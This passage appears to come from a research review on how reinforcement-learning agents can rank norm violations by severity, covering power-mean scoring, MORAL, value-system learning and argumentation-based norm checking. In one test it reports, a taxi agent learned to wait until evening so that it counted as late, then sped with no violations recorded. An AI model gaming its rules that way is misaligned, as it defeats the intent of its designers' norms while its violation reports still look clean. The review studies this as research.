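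Here too, the agent may trade severe violations for minor ones. Suppose the overall score is the geometric mean, with an offset of 0.5 that changes a minor norm's score x to (x + 0.5)/1.5. A policy that scores 0.99 on the severe norm and 0.2 on the minor one gets 0.68 overall. A policy that scores 0.95 and 0.9 gets 0.94, so the agent accepts more violations of the severe norm in return for far fewer of the minor one.

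The logic does guarantee a minimum for each objective. If two objectives have a power mean of y with exponent -2, neither can be below 1/√(2/y² - 1). The paper says that an overall score of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.38 for each, but its own formula gives about 0.83. The 0.38 figure is correct for an overall score of 0.5. Even 0.83 is a weak guarantee for rare disasters. If the score is the probability of avoiding a collision, 0.83 allows a collision on 17% of trips.

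### Judging the average or averaging the judgements

The power mean is one of many nonlinear functions that can turn a vector into a single score. With any such function, the designer has to decide whether to score the average outcome or to score each outcome and then average the scores. A weighted sum gives the same result either way.

The hospital's second lawn shows the difference. When the score was the reward minus 0.2 times the square of the number of steps, going around scored 0, cutting the corner 0.2 and going straight across -1.2. Compare cutting the corner with tossing a coin between the other two routes:

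| Policy | Average outcome | Score of the average outcome | Average of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the corner | 3 steps, reward 2 | 2 - 1.8 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tossing a coin | 3 steps, reward 3 | 3 - 1.8 = 1.2 | (0 - 1.2)/2 = -0.6 |

The hospital will prefer the coin if it judges the average outcome, but the corner if it averages its judgements of each possible outcome. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) explain that judging the average makes sense for decisions that repeat many times, but does not optimise the outcome on any particular occasion.

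Averaging the judgements requires the agent to remember what has already happened. Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose score is the product of two rewards and who can still earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). The first option looks better, with a product of 1 instead of 0. But if the agent has already earned (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), so the second option is better, with a product of 100 instead of 11. The usual Q-learning update counts only future rewards, so it would lead the agent to choose the first option.

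Their algorithm therefore computes the best action for each combination of state, total reward so far and steps remaining. It rounds the totals to keep the number of combinations manageable, and they prove that the result is close to optimal if the function is smooth. Undiscounted counts of violations are whole numbers, so they would not need rounding. With discounting, the counts can vary continuously, so a rule under which the score suddenly drops at the fourth step on the grass is not smooth, and the proof would not cover it.

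Scoring each trip and then averaging the scores gives a single severe violation a fixed, finite weight, as in Huemer. A trip either includes a collision or does not, so if a collision lowers the trip's score by W, a probability p of a collision lowers the average by p × W, however complicated the scoring function is. A small enough risk of collision will therefore always be worth taking for some lesser benefit. A designer who wants to allow at most one collision in a million trips has to average the outcomes first and then score that average, because no single trip can show whether the robot has kept to that rate.

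## Where the severity order comes from

The severity order stored in a reward vector has to come from people. If the hospital moved "keep off the lawn" from the bottom of its list to the top, the same algorithms would run just as well, and no one could detect the mistake from the violation counts. People can write the order down, reveal it through their choices or argue about it.

### Writing the order down

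Designers set most of the rankings so far. *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) lets designers do the same with moral values. The designer lists values such as prudence, honesty and greed, and marks each as positive, negative or neutral. The marks can differ between agents, since obedience may be good in one and bad in another. The designer then scores every transition on every value: 1 if it promotes the value, -1 if it goes against the value and 0 if it does neither.

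The reward is then a vector of four counts. Promoting a positive value causes good, and promoting a negative one causes harm. Going against a negative value repairs harm, and going against a positive one undoes good. Stojanovski and colleagues compare three policies, none of which undoes any good:

| Policy | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 |
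| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Their rule puts harm first. It minimises

harm caused - (1 - ε) × harm repaired,

where ε is between 0 and 1, and then picks the policy that does the most good among those that remain. With ε = 0.1, blue scores 1, green 1.1 and red 2, so blue is best and red is worst. Without ε, blue and green would tie, and the agent would have no reason to prefer avoiding a harm to causing and then repairing it.

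A designer with different principles could use the same counts. One who put good first would choose red, and one who subtracted unrepaired harm from good would give all three policies a score of 1. Stojanovski and colleagues say their model can accommodate different ethical frameworks, but they work through only the harm-first rule and report no experiments.

Their model also does not rank one kind of harm above another, because every negative value counts the same. An action that promotes both greed and dishonesty counts as twice as bad as one that promotes cruelty alone. Repair can make this worse. With ε = 0.01, causing 50 harms and repairing them all scores 0.5, which is better than causing one harm and leaving it unrepaired. That may be reasonable for 50 broken cups and one broken plate, but not if the 50 harms are injuries. Stojanovski and colleagues leave hierarchies of values to future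 work.

### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

People who cannot state their priorities may still be able to show how they would act, or say which of two outcomes is better. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) uses both kinds of evidence.

The first step turns demonstrations into a reward vector with one component for each expert. For each expert, a neural network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to act so that the network cannot. The trained network then provides a reward for acting like that expert. The designer can add hand-written components, such as a task reward.

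The second step learns a weight for each component. The method starts by treating all non-negative weights up to a fixed size as equally likely and trains the agent on their average. It then asks an expert to compare two of the agent's runs. If r₁ and r₂ are the total reward vectors of the runs and w is the vector of weights, the method assumes that

P(the expert prefers run 1) = exp(w·r₁) / (exp(w·r₁) + exp(w·r₂)).

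An expert says which of two runs is better. Each answer makes some weights more likely and others less likely, and training continues with the new average of the weights. The method selects pairs of runs that will rule out many weights whichever run the expert prefers.

In the first test, an agent has 75 steps to rescue six people from a burning room and to spend time at a fire extinguisher. Peschl and colleagues supplied a task reward for the extinguisher and 50 demonstrations of rescuing people. A program answered the comparisons, always preferring the run that saved more people and using time at the extinguisher only to break ties. They compared MORAL with an earlier method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone:

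| Method | Comparisons | People saved | Steps at the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Single learned reward | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

MORAL did much better on the lesser goal with far fewer comparisons. But it also had the demonstrations and the task reward, so the test does not show how much of the advantage came from using a vector.

In the second test, an agent could deliver packages, help people or clean dirty tiles, and had to avoid breaking vases. One set of demonstrations favoured helping and the other cleaning, but both avoided the vases. With 25 comparisons per run, MORAL usually came close to the requested balance between delivering, helping and cleaning. Peschl and colleagues also removed the delivery reward and answered the comparisons in favour of breaking vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because neither reward component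 learned from the demonstrations rewarded breaking them. This protection depends on every component being safe. When the delivery reward was included, the agent broke more vases as that reward's weight increased.

A real person would answer less consistently than these programs. When Peschl and colleagues replaced a tenth of the answers with random ones, the match with the requested balance became much worse.

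### Why comparisons cannot establish a strict order

The answers in the rescue test followed a strict order, but MORAL can learn only weights. Suppose its two components count the people saved and the steps at the extinguisher, with weights w₁ and w₂. The expert prefers a run that saves one more person but spends 30 fewer steps at the extinguisher. That run has the higher weighted sum only if w₁ is more than 30 times w₂, so this answer sets only a lower limit on w₁/w₂.

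Every other answer of this kind also sets a lower limit on w₁/w₂. If one run saves d₁ more people and spends d₂ fewer steps at the extinguisher, preferring it shows that w₁/w₂ is above d₂/d₁. After any finite number of comparisons, every ratio above the highest of these limits, K, fits all the answers. If K is 30, a ratio of 31 fits, but an agent with that ratio would abandon a person for 32 more steps at the extinguisher. A strict order would need a ratio above every possible limit, so no finite ratio can produce one.

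Averaging the weights does not solve this. If the answers ruled out every ratio up to 30 and left the other weights equally likely, the average weights would have a ratio of about 60, and the agent would then abandon a person for 61 steps.

In this test, any ratio above 75 would rank all runs correctly, because no run lasts longer than 75 steps. The expert would have to answer a fairly extreme question to establish such a ratio, which could still be too low for a longer emergency.

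The answers cannot show that the expert has a strict order either, because someone with a very large but finite weight would have given the same answers. A single accepted trade, however, would rule out a strict order. A designer who wants one therefore has to assume it and use the comparisons only to find out which norm in each pair ranks higher. This is much easier, since ten norms make only 45 pairs.

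Comparing completed runs also does not reveal a person's attitude to risk. To learn whether someone would accept a tiny chance of a collision to save the lawn, the designer would have to ask about probabilities as well as outcomes.

### Groups with different priorities

MORAL can learn from several demonstrators, but one expert's answers determine the weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns one reward vector for everyone and separate weights for groups of people with different priorities. This design assumes that people in a society largely agree on what a value such as safety means but disagree about how much it matters.

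Each person compares pairs of runs on each value separately, for example by saying which run is safer, and also says which run is better overall. The algorithm puts each person in the group whose weights best predict that person's overall choices. It then adjusts the weights and the reward vector to fit the answers, and repeats both steps. Meanwhile, an agent learns to act under each group's weights, and its runs provide new pairs for people to compare.

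Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated people. In a firefighting environment, 15 of them gave five different sets of weights to professionalism and to saving lives at all costs. In a driving environment, 28 of them gave 14 different sets of weights to reaching the destination, pedestrian safety and comfort. The comparison methods were PbMORL, which learns a reward vector without looking for groups, and an earlier version of the new method that asks no further questions during training. The averages over ten runs were:

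| Environment | Method | Overall choices predicted | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | New method | 96.8% | 4–5 |
| Firefighting | PbMORL | 92.2% | 2–4 |
| Firefighting | Earlier version | 91.5% | 2 |
| Driving | New method | 90.8% | 4–6 |
| Driving | PbMORL | 89.0% | 5–9 |
| Driving | Earlier version | 77.1% | 1–5 |

In the driving environment, the new method predicted overall choices only slightly better than PbMORL, but its reward vector was better at identifying the safer run, matching the simulated people's judgments in 88% of comparisons, against 75% for PbMORL. The policies were less exact than the predictions. In the firefighting environment, only 47% of the groups' policies were exactly on the best Pareto front that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had found, although most came close. Sometimes two groups with different weights got the same policy.

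These percentages count every comparison equally, so a mistake about a pedestrian counts the same as a mistake about a bumpy road. A method could score above 90% and still be wrong about most of the serious cases if they were rare. Reporting the errors separately for each level of severity would be more useful for ranking violations.

The method also cannot represent a strict order. Its formula keeps every weight above zero, so enough comfort can always make up for a loss of safety.

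### When people disagree about which norm is graver

A separate policy for each group works for a household robot that serves one person, but a hospital robot shares its paths with everyone, so the hospital has to choose a single policy.

Voting on each pair of norms may not produce an order. Suppose a nurse, a gardener and a patient rank three of the hospital's norms from most to least serious:

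| Person | Most serious | Second | Least serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Blocking a doorway | Late delivery | Walking on the lawn |
| Gardener | Walking on the lawn | Blocking a doorway | Late delivery |
| Patient | Late delivery | Walking on the lawn | Blocking a doorway |

Two of the three people think blocking a doorway is worse than a late delivery. Two think a late delivery is worse than walking on the lawn, and two think walking on the lawn is worse than blocking a doorway. The majority's ranking is circular, although each person's ranking is consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

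The hospital could keep only the comparisons everyone agrees on. If all three put hitting a person first, that norm would rank above the others, which would stay incomparable with each other, as in a rulebook. This avoids overruling anybody but gives the robot less guidance. Averaging people's weights would always give an answer, but it could be a compromise that none of them accepts.

### Arguing about which norms apply

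People who agree on a norm may still disagree about a violation because they see the circumstances differently. *What If Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes π-NoCCHIO, a system for handling such disagreements. Each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, has an "avatar", a set of rules for generating that stakeholder's arguments. After each action, the avatars produce arguments about whether each norm applies.

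For example, one norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis are an exception. The police reply that the exception does not hold if a parking space is nearby. The system accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat everything that does. The parking argument therefore defeats the exception, and a taxi that stops on the road next to an empty car park breaks the norm. If two arguments attack each other and neither wins, a ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them.

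The avatars determine whether a violation has occurred but not how serious it is, and every violation counts as -1. The thesis suggests giving each norm its own signal and then ranking or weighting the norms, but does not test this. A designer who added severity levels would still have to get the order from another source.

The tests used a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi earned 77 points out of a possible 79 without breaking a norm. In another test, a simulated operator sometimes kept the speed limit in force when an exception would normally have applied, and the taxi obeyed. On a map with a shortcut across the pavement, the taxi took the shortcut when its tolerance was one violation, but not when it was zero.

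Writing the avatars' arguments by hand takes time and expertise, so the thesis also presents ARIA, an algorithm that learns them from data. Its average accuracy was 91.5% on six standard datasets, including medical diagnoses and votes in the US Congress. These results measure how well ARIA classifies examples, but they don't test whether it can find the exceptions to a norm.

A seventh dataset comes closer to severity. It contains 200 judgements from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Two versions of ARIA each predicted 98.4% of the judgements in a test set. In one case, both versions chose to spare two people who were crossing legally over five who were crossing illegally. A difference in the number of children could have changed the first version's choice, but in the second version nothing could outweigh the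 fact that the two were crossing legally.

The data could not have shown how far the priority in this second version extends, even though that version looks like a strict priority that ARIA found in people's judgements. The dataset records only whether one outcome involves fewer, more or the same number of people, so it treats sparing two people instead of five the same as sparing two instead of five hundred.

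Laws and social customs are another possible source. The thesis reviews methods for identifying norms. Some search legal texts and contracts for words such as "must", while others track which actions people avoid or punish. The review compares the methods on seven questions, such as whether they can detect prohibitions and keep up with changing norms, but none of the questions is about severity. Penalties might provide a rough ranking, but the size of a fine can also reflect how hard an offence is to detect.

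### Severity that depends on the context

Severity can also change with the circumstances. Stojanovski and colleagues point out that driving at the speed limit near a school may be less prudent when classes have just ended. Wray and colleagues' state-dependent order can represent such changes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest switching between sets of weights under identifiable conditions, but leave this to future work.

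If the order depends on the context, the agent may have a reason to change the context. In one of the taxi tests, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and a late taxi was allowed to break the speed limit. Waiting before picking up the passenger carried no penalty, so the taxi learned to make itself late by waiting until evening, and then drove fast with zero violations counted.

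Waiting for a different context is sometimes legitimate. If the hospital ranked walking on the lawn as less serious after dark because patients sit there during the day, a robot with no deadline would be right to wait until nightfall. To distinguish this from cheating, the designer has to know the reason for the exception, which the violation count does not include.

### Language models

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also discuss methods for training language models on the preferences of different people. They report that Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) group people by their preferences but train a single model for all groups. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues (2024) learn rewards for several goals and weight them when the model is in use, so it can adapt to new users. Xinran Wang and colleagues (2025) set explicit constraints on values, but finding constraints that are both desirable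 and achievable takes a lot of interaction.

None of these methods, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe them, grades violations by severity. Weighted rewards still allow trades between helpfulness and harm, and constraints don't determine what the model should do when it cannot satisfy them all. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report no results for a language model trained on a severity order, and their experiments use only the firefighting and driving environments.
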